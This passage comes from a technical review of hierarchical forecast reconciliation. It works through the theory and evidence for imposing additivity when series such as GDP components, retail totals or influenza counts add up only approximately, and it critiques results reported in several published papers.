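Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai are *pretrained* models, which learn from large collections of series and can then forecast new ones without further training. *Pythia* (2026) lists Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, Timer-S1 and Toto 2 among their successors. According to *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), Chronos-2 can use information from related series. A forecaster could therefore give it a parent and its children together, which might narrow the gap between the parent's forecast and the sum of the children's forecasts but wouldn't guarantee that they match.

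Nixtla's *What is hierarchical forecasting?* recommends reconciling the forecasts of the company's pretrained model, TimeGPT, and claims that reconciliation often gives more robust predictions. This is a vendor's general claim, so it is weak evidence about accuracy.

The OLS guarantee also applies to pretrained models, but only a backtest can show how large the improvement is relative to the remaining errors. The backtest should use means, because some of these models produce quantiles and reconciling medians can make the absolute error worse. MinT also needs a record of past errors, which the forecaster would have to create by running the model at earlier dates.

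A backtest would take little compute because the model needs no retraining, and each forecast could serve as its own control. But the test data should be newer than the model's training data. The tourism, traffic and Wikipedia series have been public for years, so a pretrained model's training data may already include the values it is supposed to forecast.

### Small test sets and variation between runs

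Training a network with and without a constraint shows the constraint's effect for one architecture, one dataset and one way of training. The comparison is fair only if researchers tune both versions equally well. Repeating the training shows how much the result depends on random starting values, but not how much it depends on the test period. Tsiourvas and colleagues describe testing on only the last 1 to 12 time steps of each dataset, which is a single day for both Wikipedia and traffic. Autoformer's 36% improvement, the largest in their table, therefore comes from ten training runs tested on the same day.

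One of the paper's results also conflicts with the theory. Applying OLS reconciliation after training raised TimesNet's root mean squared error on four of the five datasets and Autoformer's on tourism by 12%. OLS reconciliation can't raise this error if the data add up, the same forecasts are scored before and after reconciliation, and the score is the one the paper defines. At least one of these conditions must have failed, which makes the smaller differences in the same table harder to trust.

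Results for the same model also vary between papers. Hier-E2E's score on Australian employment was 0.017 in the tests by Négiar and colleagues and 0.051 in those by Utkarsh and colleagues. This threefold difference is much larger than any effect of the constraint on that dataset, and may be due to different test periods, settings or ways of calculating the score.

Ten runs are too few to detect the small improvements that reconciliation usually brings. Given how much TimesNet's employment results varied, a difference would have to be about 11% to exceed twice its standard error. Detecting a 2% improvement by that standard would take more than 300 independent runs of each version.

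## Theory: when the data add up only approximately

Every guarantee so far requires the actual values to add up exactly, but many published totals differ from the sum of their published parts. When they do, coherent forecasts can't all be exactly right. Imposing additivity may still improve the forecasts, depending on how much of the discrepancy (the actual parent minus the sum of its actual children) was predictable and whether the base forecasts had already captured it.

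### Where discrepancies come from

One cause is that the series are measured separately. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates gross domestic product from spending and gross domestic income from earnings. The two should be equal, but their components come from different data sources and methods, so the errors don't match. *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (BEA, 2025) lists the sources and methods for each component. FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, includes the difference as a quarterly series, *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy*, which goes back to 1946. Surveys have the same problem if the national and regional figures come from different samples.

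Data can also fail to add up because of reporting errors and delays in aggregating and revising them, both common in epidemic forecasting (Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues, 2023, *When Rigidity Hurts*). If a state adds 50 late cases to its total a week before the counties add them to theirs, the state total exceeds the sum of the county totals by 50 for that week.

A child series can be missing. A retail chain's total may include online sales that belong to no store. In an electricity network, the missing part is the energy lost as heat between the substation and the customers' meters.

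Series that add up in the raw data may not add up after seasonal adjustment. Suppose North has 72 thousand visitor nights in July and South has 36 thousand. Dividing by seasonal factors of 1.2 and 0.9 gives 60 and 40, which sum to 100. If the statistical office adjusts the national total of 108 separately, with a factor of 1.1, it gets 98.2, a discrepancy of −1.8.

| Cause | Typical discrepancy | Predictable from past data? |
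|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling errors | Either sign, new each period | No |
| Separate data sources | Either sign, may last for years | Partly |
| Late revisions | Largest in the latest periods | If one level always updates first |
| Separate seasonal adjustment | Small, near zero over a year | If the same months recur |
| Missing children | Same sign every period | Mostly |
| Electricity losses | Always positive | Mostly, from the load |
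| Chain-linked volumes | Grows away from the base year | Mostly |

Independent sampling errors cause zero-mean noise, while missing child series, electricity losses and chain-linking cause persistent discrepancies. The other causes can produce either kind. A discrepancy that averages zero can still be predictable rather than noise, for example if it is −1.8 every July and other months cancel it out.

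### Chain-linked GDP

Chain-linking stops the components from adding up to the total, even when every measurement is perfect. To measure the volume of GDP, with price changes removed, statistical offices calculate each year's growth using recent prices and compound the growth rates.

Suppose an economy spends 50 on computers and 50 on services in the first year. The quantity of computers then doubles every year while their price halves, and services stay the same. Measured at the previous year's prices, output grows by 50% in each of the next two years, so the chained total is 100, 150 and 225. At first-year prices, computers are worth 50, 100 and 200, and services are worth 50 throughout. The parts therefore sum to 250 in the third year, and the discrepancy (the total minus the sum of the parts) is −25. It arises because the chained total gives computers less weight as they get cheaper,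 while the sum of the parts still values them at first-year prices.

The US formula averages growth at old and new prices, but its chained-dollar estimates still usually don't add up. A table note in BEA's journal, the Survey of Current Business (1998), explains that this is because the weights come from more than one period. The table includes a residual line for the difference.

A and B below are two FRED residual series, both titled *Real gross domestic product*, in billions of 2017 dollars. Their signs probably differ because each is GDP minus a different set of detailed series.

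| Residual | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −41.9 | −58.0 | −105.3 | −122.2 | −209.3 |
| B | 15.1 | 33.7 | 30.8 | 38.0 | 25.8 |

Requiring the forecasts to add up amounts to forecasting a residual of zero. For both series, the previous year's residual was a better forecast than zero in every year from 2022 to 2025.

### The cost of a false constraint

Let *g* be the gap between the parent's base forecast and the sum of the children's, and *d* the discrepancy. Write $e_0$ for the parent's forecast error and $e_i$ for each child's, counting errors as forecast minus actual value. Then

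$$
g - d = e_0 - \sum_i e_i .
$$

OLS reconciliation lowers the parent's forecast by *g*/(*n* + 1) and raises each child's by the same amount. Expanding the squares shows that the total squared error changes by

$$
\frac{g^2}{n+1} - \frac{2g}{n+1}\Big(e_0 - \sum_i e_i\Big) = \frac{g^2 - 2g(g-d)}{n+1} = \frac{d^2-(g-d)^2}{n+1}.
$$

The base forecasts imply a discrepancy equal to their gap, *g*, and the reconciled forecasts imply a discrepancy of zero. The formula compares the squared errors of these two implied forecasts. OLS reconciliation therefore helps exactly when zero is closer than *g* to the true discrepancy. The table shows the result for a gap of 10 and two children.

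| Actual discrepancy | −3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total squared error | −53.3 | −33.3 | −13.3 | 0 | +6.7 | +33.3 |

The break-even point is half the gap. A geometric condition in the paper by Nespoli and colleagues gives the same result. It implies that an adjustment reduces the error unless the actual values lie more than halfway from the reconciled forecasts to the base forecasts.

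In the formula, (*g* − *d*)² can't be negative, so false additivity can raise the total squared error by at most *d*²/(*n* + 1). With a discrepancy of 6 and two children, that limit is 12, however good the base forecasts were. A forecaster can safely ignore discrepancies that are tiny compared with ordinary forecast errors.

### What happens on average

Averaged over many forecasts, the change in total squared error is

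$$
\frac{2E[gd]-E[g^2]}{n+1}.
$$

If the discrepancy is unpredictable, with a mean of zero and no correlation with the gap, then *E*[*gd*] is zero and the expected gain is *E*[*g*²]/(*n* + 1), the same as for data that add up exactly. This gain is a smaller percentage of the total error, though, because the noise makes every method's forecasts less accurate.

Reconciliation can even help because past data are noisy. If every forecast repeats last month's value, the gap is last month's discrepancy. When discrepancies are independent from month to month, that gap is pure noise, and closing it keeps the noise out of the new forecasts. When discrepancies average zero and each month's has a correlation of *ρ* with the previous month's, the expected change in total squared error is (2*ρ* − 1)*E*[*d*²]/(*n* + 1), so reconciliation helps if *ρ* is below 0.5 and does harm if it is above.

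The harm comes from predictable discrepancies that the base forecasts had captured. Suppose a chain has two stores and online sales that vary unpredictably around 6 a month. The base forecasts allow for the 6 but also make unrelated mistakes, so the gap is 6 plus an error with a mean of zero and a variance of 16. Then *E*[*g*²] is 36 + 16 = 52 and *E*[*gd*] is 36, so OLS reconciliation raises the total squared error by (2 × 36 − 52)/3, or about 6.7, on average. If the base forecasts were worse, and the error in the gap had a variance of more than 36, reconciliation would lower the total squared error on average.

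### The best partial adjustment

A forecaster can also close only part of the gap. Multiplying every OLS adjustment by a fraction *λ* changes the expected total squared error by

$$
\frac{\lambda^2E[g^2]-2\lambda E[g(g-d)]}{n+1}.
$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *λ* to zero gives the best fraction,

$$
\lambda^* = \frac{E[g(g-d)]}{E[g^2]} = 1-\frac{E[gd]}{E[g^2]}.
$$

If the discrepancy is unpredictable noise, *λ*\* is 1 and the forecaster should close the whole gap. If the gap is an efficient forecast of the discrepancy, so that the expected discrepancy given a gap of *g* is *g*, then *E*[*gd*] equals *E*[*g*²], *λ*\* is 0, and the forecaster should leave the forecasts unchanged. Between these extremes, closing the whole gap is better than doing nothing if *λ*\* is above one half.

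For the chain with online sales, *λ*\* is 16/52, or 0.31. This is the share of the gap's mean square that comes from forecasting mistakes. Closing 31% of the gap lowers the expected total squared error by 1.6.

The US residuals show that the fraction can even fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Treating each year's residual as the gap and the next year's as the discrepancy gives a *λ*\* of 0.02 for series B, so a forecaster should have left the gap almost untouched. For series A, *λ*\* is −0.51. The residual kept growing, so the forecaster should have widened the gap by about half. These estimates use only four pairs of years and revised data, so they do little more than illustrate the formula.

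With a longer record, the forecaster can estimate *λ*\* by regressing past discrepancies on past gaps, since the slope is 1 − *λ*\*. The estimate is imprecise if the discrepancies are mostly noise. For example, if their unpredictable part is typically three times the size of the gap, four years of monthly data give a standard error of 0.43. Knowing the cause of the discrepancy is then more useful than the regression.

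MinT also needs a change. For exact data, it is equivalent to regressing each series' past errors on the past gaps, as Nguyen and colleagues showed. For inexact data, MinT's usual formula still closes the whole gap, but the regressions automatically close the estimated best fraction of it, because the parent's coefficient minus the sum of the children's is the estimate of *λ*\*.

### Forecasting the discrepancy as another child

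Partial adjustment still pulls the gap towards zero, which is the wrong target if the discrepancy is usually 6. The forecaster can instead add the discrepancy to the hierarchy as one more child. The parent then equals the sum of its children by definition, and the results for exact data apply again.

Let $\hat d$ be the forecast of the discrepancy. Holding it fixed and spreading the remaining gap, $g-\hat d$, equally over the original series changes their total squared error by

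$$
\frac{(d-\hat d)^2-(g-d)^2}{n+1}.
$$

This helps whenever $\hat d$ forecasts the discrepancy better than the gap does. Setting $\hat d = 0$ gives the formula for a false constraint. For the chain with online sales, forecasting a discrepancy of 6 lowers the expected error by 16/3, or about 5.3, more than three times as much as the best partial adjustment does.

The forecaster could also adjust the new child's forecast along with the others. OLS would give it the same share of the adjustment as every other series, but the OLS guarantee would then cover a total that includes the squared error for the discrepancy, which may not matter to anyone. Variance scaling doesn't distinguish a bad forecast from an unpredictable series, so it would let the new child absorb much of the gap even if the discrepancy is pure noise and zero is its best forecast. MinT with the correct covariances would leave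 that forecast at zero.

National accounts already contain such children, called statistical discrepancies. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo included them as series when they reconciled quarterly GDP forecasts for 19 euro-area countries, using GDP's breakdowns by output, income and expenditure. Fourteen of the countries have no discrepancy in any breakdown. Portugal has one for output; Austria, Estonia and Finland each have one for expenditure; and Ireland has one for each of the three breakdowns.

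With ARIMA base forecasts from 2010 to 2019, variance scaling lowered the mean squared error in every country, by 7% to 25% in the five countries with a discrepancy series and by 2% to 27% in the others. So the discrepancy series don't seem to have reduced the improvement, although nobody ran the test without them. OLS raised the error by more than 30% in 12 countries, mostly small ones, probably because it adjusts a small country's series by as much as a large country's.

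A separately measured total can also have more than one set of children. Reconciling Australia's income and expenditure hierarchies separately, for example, produces two different GDP forecasts. *Fully reconciled GDP forecasts from Income and Expenditure sides* (Bisaglia, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto, 2020) reconciled both hierarchies at once to get a single forecast. In the later paper by Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, doing so with variance scaling lowered the mean squared error of GDP forecasts four quarters ahead by 13%, compared with 9% using income alone and 12% using expenditure alone.

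Both of these tests use GDP at current prices, which avoids the problem of chain-linking.

### Correcting the weights

Chain-linked volumes don't add up to their total, but their growth rates do if each is weighted by its share of the previous year's spending. In the economy with computers and services, computer output grows by 100% in the third year and services output doesn't grow. Each made up half of the previous year's spending, so the weighted average is 50%, which is exactly how much the chained total grows. For US data, BEA recommends a formula for contributions to growth that solves the problem in the same way.

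The theory for exact data needs a linear relation, not necessarily a plain sum, so it also covers weighted averages. But the weights change. One year ahead, a forecaster can use last year's spending shares as weights. Further ahead, the weights depend on future prices, and in the US formula this is true even one year ahead. Approximate weights are still likely to be better than equal weights, which probably caused the large errors for the North East in the test of UK regional growth.

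### Using the true nonlinear relation

In other cases the relation is known but isn't linear. The energy lost in a power line rises with the square of the current, so a line that loses 4 units when it delivers 100 loses about 16 when it delivers 200. Subtracting a constant 4 units, or a constant 4%, would understate the loss when demand is high.

Ratios, such as the unemployment rate, are more common. Taking logarithms turns a ratio into a difference, to which linear reconciliation applies, but the logarithms of the regional numbers don't add up to the logarithm of the national one. Girolimetto and colleagues therefore impose the sums and the ratios together. They look for the set of forecasts nearest to the original ones that satisfies all these constraints, with distances weighted as in MinT. The solution has no explicit formula, so a computer has to search for it step by step.

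They tested it on US male mortality from 1969 to 2019, using deaths, population and death rates for the country and its nine census divisions. The base forecasts of the rates came from the Lee–Carter model, a standard mortality model, and those of deaths and population came from ARIMA. The table shows the average change in root mean squared error, relative to the base forecasts, for the method with shrinkage and for a bottom-up approach that adds up the forecasts of deaths and population and then divides deaths by population.

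| Method | Rates, 1-year horizon | Rates, 10-year horizon | Deaths and population, 1-year horizon | Deaths and population, 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, then divide | −50.2% | +0.3% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| Nonlinear reconciliation | −52.3% | −7.7% | −1.0% | −1.8% |

At the one-year horizon, nearly all of the gain comes from replacing a poor direct forecast of the rate with a simple division. Reconciliation contributes more at ten years, where it beats both the direct forecast and the division.

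The results for Australian unemployment are weaker. Two years ahead, variance scaling lowered the error for unemployment rates by 2% relative to the base forecasts, but shrinkage raised it by 1% and OLS by 12%. Girolimetto and colleagues write that shrinkage and OLS still outperform the base forecasts at this horizon, but their own figures contradict this. OLS probably did poorly in part because it treats a percentage point of unemployment and a unit in a count of people as equally large.

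Nonlinear relations also have a drawback that sums don't. Even the best forecasts can violate them, because the means of variables linked by a nonlinear relation need not satisfy it, as Hu and Kang (2026) point out in *Coherence is not enough*. Nespoli and colleagues use a parabola as an example. Suppose *x* is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a second series is always *x*². The forecasts with the smallest expected squared error are 0 for *x* and 1 for *x*², which don't lie on the parabola. The nearest points that do are (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5). Moving the forecasts to either point raises the expected total squared error from 1 to 1.75.

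The solution, similar to the one for medians, is to apply the relation to each simulated future instead of to the averages. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (Biswas, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One method moves every simulated future to the nearest point that satisfies the relation. The other treats the direct forecast of a ratio as a noisy measurement and uses it to revise the forecasts of the numerator and denominator. The revision is small if the direct forecast has been unreliable. Both methods generally improved accuracy on artificial data, Swiss population statistics and Australian tourism ratios, and the second was slightly better and much faster.

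### Using a soft constraint

If the forecaster doesn't know the form of the discrepancy, a soft constraint is a simple alternative. Suppose the forecaster chooses the adjustments that minimise their sum of squares plus *κ* times the square of the gap that remains. The solution closes a fraction

$$
\lambda = \frac{\kappa(n+1)}{1+\kappa(n+1)}
$$

of the gap. A penalty of zero leaves the forecasts alone, and an infinite one gives OLS reconciliation. With two children and *κ* = 1, the forecaster closes three quarters of the gap. For forecasts that already exist, a soft constraint of this kind is therefore the same as partial adjustment, and the best penalty is the one that makes *λ* equal to *λ*\*.

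In a neural network, the penalty also affects what the model learns. Kamarthi and colleagues penalise differences between the parent's predicted distribution and the one its children's distributions imply. For each series, their network also learns how to weight the series' own base forecast against a combination of all the base forecasts.

A penalty on the training forecasts doesn't limit the gap between a parent's forecast and the sum of its children's on new data. *CoRe*, by Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, therefore applies the penalty to the weights and constants of the network's last layer, which is linear. If the parent's weights and constant equal the sums of its children's, the forecasts add up for any input. If they are only close to those sums, the gap stays small as long as the layer's inputs stay small, and the network rescales those inputs to keep them in a normal range.

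Both penalties pull the gap towards zero, so they suit noisy data better than data with a steady discrepancy. For a chain with online sales of about 6 a month, a strong penalty would train the network to ignore sales that occur every month. Leaving the constants out of the *CoRe* penalty would avoid this, because the network could then learn a fixed discrepancy without increasing the penalty, which would still discourage other gaps.

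## Tests on data that add up only approximately

In theory, forcing forecasts to add up still helps when the discrepancy is pure noise, but it can hurt when the discrepancy is predictable and the base forecasts already allow for it. Few researchers have checked this. Most of the evidence comes from two papers on neural networks with soft constraints. One uses health data that don't quite add up, and the other uses exact hierarchies from which the researchers deleted some series.

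### Influenza and a symptom survey

Kamarthi and colleagues call their network PROFHIT. It predicts a normal distribution for every series. If *g* is the gap between a parent's mean and the sum of its children's means, the penalty on that parent is

$$
\frac{\sigma^2+g^2}{4s^2}+\frac{s^2+g^2}{4\sigma^2}-\frac12 ,
$$

where σ² is the parent's predicted variance and *s*² is the sum of the children's predicted variances. (If the parent is a weighted average, the formula uses weighted means and variances.)

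If the forecasts are 100 for a country and 55 and 35 for its two regions, the regional forecasts add up to 10 less than the national one. The penalty for this gap is 12.5 when the forecast variances are 4, 2 and 2, but only 0.5 when they are 100, 50 and 50, so the same gap is penalized less when the forecasts are more uncertain.

Adding up the children's variances treats their errors as uncorrelated. But an influenza wave that surprises forecasters usually hits many states at once, so the national variance should be larger than the sum. The penalty then favours national forecasts that are too confident or state forecasts that are too wide.

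Three of the five test datasets add up exactly: Australian tourism, Australian employment and Wikipedia page views. The other two each have 61 series, for the United States, its ten health regions and the states. One gives the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness from 2004 to 2020. The other is a daily Facebook survey of Covid-19 symptoms from December 2020 to August 2021.

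In the influenza data, nearly all of the discrepancy is between the regions and their states. The average deviation between those levels is 3.41 on the paper's scale, against 0.043 between the nation and the regions. In the survey data, the corresponding deviations are 2.83 and 1.27. The 2.83 is odd, because Kamarthi and colleagues calculated the regional survey values from the state values. They may have used different weights when they measured the deviation. If so, part of this discrepancy comes from the weights rather than measurement error, and that part would probably persist from day to day.

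The next table shows how hard constraints performed on these two datasets. The first three rows are the most directly comparable because they use the same network, TSFNP. Empirical risk is Ben Taieb and Koo's regression method, and CRPS is the continuous ranked probability score. Lower figures are better.

| Forecasts | Influenza: percentage error | Influenza: CRPS | Survey: percentage error | Survey: CRPS |
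|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSFNP, no constraint | 12.8 | 0.46 | 15.4 | 5.53 |
| TSFNP with MinT | 10.6 | 0.63 | 12.2 | 5.39 |
| TSFNP with empirical risk | 11.9 | 0.62 | 13.2 | 6.14 |
| Hier-E2E | 15.7 | 0.42 | 12.6 | 4.12 |
| PROFHIT | 8.9 | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.43 |

MinT lowered the percentage error by 18% for influenza and 20% for the survey, even though it imposed a constraint that the data violate. It also raised the CRPS for influenza by 37%. Kamarthi and colleagues write that MinT did worse than the unconstrained network on these datasets, which is true of the CRPS for influenza but not of the percentage error on either dataset.

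The false constraint probably did not cause the worse CRPS on the influenza data. On the tourism data, where the constraint is true, MinT halved the percentage error but still raised the CRPS from 0.21 to 0.50. MinT adjusted samples from a network trained without the constraint, and such adjustments can make forecasts overconfident, as they did in the tests of projection layers. The influenza forecasts' intervals did become less reliable. The average gap between their stated confidence and the share of outcomes that fell inside them rose from 3.4 to 8.2 percentage points.

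### PROFHIT without its penalty

Kamarthi and colleagues tested the soft constraint directly by also training PROFHIT without the penalty. In a third version, they trained the network with the penalty and then tuned its final part for each series without the penalty. The coverage error in the last two columns is the difference, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual coverage.

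| Dataset | CRPS: no penalty | CRPS: penalty | CRPS: penalty, then tuning without it | Coverage error: no penalty | Coverage error: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism (exact) | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 21 | 9 |
| Employment (exact) | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 26 | 14 |
| Wikipedia (exact) | 0.227 | 0.184 | 0.216 | 35 | 13 |
| Influenza (approximate) | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 16 | 4 |
| Survey (approximate) | 1.17 | 1.43 | 1.18 | 24 | 8 |

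The penalty lowered the CRPS by 19% to 40% on the exact datasets, made almost no difference on the influenza data, and raised the CRPS by 22% on the survey data. These results would be expected if the discrepancies in the health data are partly predictable. Tuning without the penalty made the forecasts worse on all three exact datasets and better on both approximate ones, which also fits this explanation. The penalty improved interval coverage on every dataset.

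The paper's results for each level of the hierarchy contradict its average scores. For influenza, CRPS is lower with the penalty at the national, regional and state levels, so the average must be lower too. The survey results conflict in the same way. At least one of the two sets of figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation, so the ablation is weak evidence about accuracy on data that add up only approximately.

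Two other results suggest that the network relied less on the hierarchy when the data didn't add up. Tuning on held-out data gave a penalty weight of about 0.01 for the exact datasets and 0.001 for the approximate ones. The weight PROFHIT learned for each series' own base forecast averaged between 0.31 and 0.42 on the exact datasets, but 0.76 for influenza and 0.79 for the survey. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and a series that is easy to predict from its own past would also get a high weight.

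PROFHIT's large lead over other models is weak evidence about the effect of soft constraints, because PROFHIT also has a different base network, a different way of combining forecasts and separate final parameters for each series. Replacing the base network with an older one, DeepAR, raised the CRPS by 44% for influenza and 49% for the survey. Making all the series share final parameters raised it by 40% and 85%. In the same set of averages, removing the penalty didn't raise it.

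The penalty may be more useful when recent figures are missing. Kamarthi and colleagues deleted up to 10% of the values in the last five time steps and had each model fill them in before forecasting. PROFHIT's CRPS rose by 10% to 27%, while other models' CRPS typically rose by more than 70%. The version without the penalty deteriorated very quickly on most datasets.

### A penalty on the last layer

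In *CoRe*, Cristian and colleagues penalise the network's last layer. Let **W** and **b** be the layer's weights and constants, and let **A** be the matrix that replaces each parent with the sum of its bottom-level series. The penalty is

$$
\lVert \mathbf{W}-\mathbf{A}\mathbf{W}\rVert + \lVert \mathbf{b}-\mathbf{A}\mathbf{b}\rVert .
$$

If the layer's inputs are **z**, the combined size of the gaps is at most the first term times the length of **z**, plus the second term.

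Cristian and colleagues compare four versions of the same small recurrent network: one without a constraint, one with *CoRe*, one with PROFHIT's penalty and one with a projection layer that makes the forecasts add up exactly. The table gives the results on data that add up exactly, averaged over ten training runs. The score is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values.

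| Dataset | No constraint | *CoRe* | PROFHIT's penalty | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.060 | 0.037 |
| Employment | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Tourism | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

*CoRe* and the hard constraint lowered the error on all three datasets, though only slightly for traffic. But without a constraint, the tourism network scored 1.10, which is worse than the score of exactly 1 from forecasting zero for every series. Reconciliation helps bad forecasts most, so these results probably overstate how much a constraint would improve a more accurate model.

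The large difference between *CoRe* and the hard constraint on the tourism data must also come from training, because a constraint that holds in the data does not exclude accurate forecasts. Cristian and colleagues suggest that soft constraints make accurate solutions easier to find during training.

They also trained ten networks at each of several penalty weights. The validation error was highest with no penalty, fell until the weight reached about 0.04 and then rose again. They seem to have used data that add up exactly here, so the best weight is probably not a compromise between accuracy and a slightly false constraint. They explain the rise by saying that a heavy penalty makes training concentrate on additivity rather than accuracy.

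The employment network shows why a moderate penalty helps. Its training error soon fell almost to zero while its validation error rose sharply, a typical sign of overfitting. The validation error then fell as training made the last layer more coherent. Other ways of restraining the weights, such as pulling them all towards zero, might have helped as much. Without a comparison to these methods, the experiment can't show how much of the gain is due to additivity.

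The two papers report opposite effects of PROFHIT's penalty on tourism data. In the ablation by Kamarthi and colleagues, the penalty lowered the CRPS by a third. Cristian and colleagues found that the CRPS doubled, from 0.031 to 0.062, when they raised the penalty weight from low to high. They attribute the increase to the use of a separate normal distribution for each series. Samples drawn separately can add up closely only if every distribution is very narrow, and the predicted variances did shrink.

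### Deleting a fifth of the children

Cristian and colleagues created data that don't add up by deleting a random 20% of the bottom-level series and leaving the parents' figures unchanged. They made 20 such versions of each dataset. This resembles a retail chain that has no separate records for a fifth of its stores. The parent always exceeds the sum of the remaining children, typically by about a fifth of the parent's value, so the discrepancy is lasting and largely predictable.

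The next table shows the mean squared errors, after rescaling each dataset by its largest value. The averages give the four levels equal weight.

| Data and level | No constraint | *CoRe* | PROFHIT's penalty | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: total | 0.0997 | 0.1102 | 0.1255 | 0.1990 |
| Traffic: second level | 0.0616 | 0.0311 | 0.0275 | 0.0516 |
| Traffic: third level | 0.0226 | 0.0147 | 0.0187 | 0.0156 |
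| Traffic: bottom level | 0.0053 | 0.0167 | 0.0412 | 0.0050 |
| Traffic: average | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.068 |
| Employment: average | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.033 |

On the traffic data, the hard constraint doubled the error for the total and lowered it at every other level. *CoRe* had the lowest average error, but compared with no constraint, its error was 11% higher for the total and three times as high at the bottom level. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract of equal or better accuracy at all levels.

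On the traffic data, the hard constraint did much more harm than the predictable discrepancy made necessary, so most of the harm must have come from how the network trained. Suppose the traffic total is 100 and the remaining 160 or so bottom-level series sum to 80. A network with a hard constraint could raise each bottom-level forecast by 0.125 and still forecast the total correctly. The bottom-level forecasts would then be a quarter too high, but this would add only about 2.5 to the squared error summed over all series. On the same scale, the unconstrained network's average error for the total was already 26, or more than 670 when squared.

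*CoRe*'s advantage over the hard constraint is just as difficult to attribute to the discrepancy. Its traffic forecasts failed to add up by an average of only 0.01 on the rescaled data, where the true discrepancy was probably at least ten times as large. The soft constraint was almost as strict as the hard one, yet *CoRe*'s average error was 36% lower.

The employment result is easier to reconcile with the theory. Even the hard constraint lowered the error, from 0.036 to 0.033, although the data violated it by about a fifth of the total. A false constraint can help if the base forecasts are bad enough, as they were here. The unconstrained network's absolute errors for the national total averaged 34% of the actual values. At the bottom level, all four versions did worse than forecasts of zero would have, on both the employment and the traffic data.

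On the tourism data, the unconstrained network was the most accurate overall when a fifth of the child series were missing. Cristian and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of series, which lets a network learn the relationships without constraints. But the unconstrained network did worst on the tourism data that add up exactly, which have even more series. The reversal fits the theory better, because the unconstrained network could learn the lasting discrepancy between parent and children, while the constraints pulled the other networks' forecasts away from it.

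The 20 versions of each dataset provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all share the same parents and the same test period, which is the last tenth of the data (about 37 days for traffic and 23 months for tourism). Something besides the deletions may also have changed. The unconstrained network's error on traffic was below 4% on the exact data, but at least 26% at every level after the deletions. The total's past values were still among the network's inputs, so losing some of the children should hardly have affected its forecast of the total.

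### When the discrepancy is noise

*Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) tests a soft penalty on data that add up exactly and on data that add up only approximately, as when separate measurements at each level introduce noise or bias. On the approximate data, the models with the penalty were more accurate than both independent forecasts and an ordinary hierarchical Bayesian model, which lets related series share information without requiring them to add up.

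With one version of the penalty, the average gap in the forecasts was between 0.25 and 0.30, while the average discrepancy in the data was between 1.16 and 1.32. The smaller gap is desirable if the discrepancy in the data is mostly noise, which can't be predicted. If the discrepancy is mostly bias, the forecasts are missing useful information.

The penalised models also scored better on the inexact data than on the exact data. Part of this difference may come from the score, which divides each model's error by the error of a naive forecast for the same data. Noise makes naive forecasts worse, so the ratio can fall even if the model's own errors don't.

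When measurements are noisy, it is also unclear what a forecast should be scored against. *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026) corrects the figures that European power systems publish for generation, consumption and cross-border flows. In each zone, generation plus imports must equal load plus exports, but reported figures can violate this balance. The paper doesn't test forecasts. A forecaster who scored predictions against the corrected figures would be using data that add up exactly, so the OLS guarantee would hold. The result would then depend partly on how well the correction had recovered the true flows.

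### Official statistics

Work at the International Monetary Fund instead treats the discrepancy as another child series. *Smooth Forecast Reconciliation* (Ando, 2024) extends MinT to keep forecasts smooth over time as well. Economists often forecast the first three quarters of a year and set the fourth to whatever the annual total requires, which can produce an implausible jump. Ando's method minimises MinT's weighted adjustments plus a penalty on changes in each series' slope, subject to all the sums.

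In one example, annual US GDP equals domestic demand plus the foreign balance plus the statistical discrepancy. The initial forecasts assume that each series will keep changing by the same amount as last year. This is questionable for the discrepancy, because zero would be a better forecast if the discrepancy is noise. If it rose from 10 to 30 last year, its initial forecasts for the next two years would be 50 and 70. Reconciliation and smoothing then modify the initial forecasts. The final forecasts were close to the IMF's published ones for every series except the discrepancy, but Ando didn't compare the forecasts in this example with actual outcomes.

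Ando backtested a simpler case, in which quarterly GDP has to match a given annual figure, over the 25 years to 2020. Smoothing lowered the error slightly compared with MinT alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both methods beat the initial forecasts, as expected, because they used the actual annual GDP for the years they were forecasting. The backtest therefore shows that smoothing doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that additivity improves it. *A Python Package to Assist Macroframework Forecasting* (Ando, Das and Orazbayev, 2025) implements the method and demonstrates it on US GDP and fiscal data.

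Ando's warning that "imposing constraints improves forecast only when they are correct" is sensible general advice but too strict as a rule. A false constraint also helps when the true discrepancy is closer to zero than to the gap between the parent forecast and the sum of the child forecasts. MinT's lower percentage errors on the health data may be an example.

The UK regional forecasts by Blagov and Krause are the clearest real-world example of harm from a slightly wrong constraint. Their model allows national growth to differ from the unweighted average of regional growth by an error term in past quarters, but they force the two to be equal in future quarters. They point out that their reconciliation formula could easily allow for an error in future quarters too. They did not test this, so it is unclear whether a soft constraint could have prevented the 40% increase in the North East's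 forecast error.

### Health services and industrial demand

Other recent networks use soft penalties without separating the kinds of discrepancy. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting* (2026) describes a network that forecasts for hospitals, five regions and a whole country. Its penalty compares the national forecast with the sums of the regional and hospital forecasts, and each regional forecast with the sum for its hospitals. Because the penalty compares forecasts only with each other, it penalises any gap between them, even if the actual hospital figures leave some patients out.

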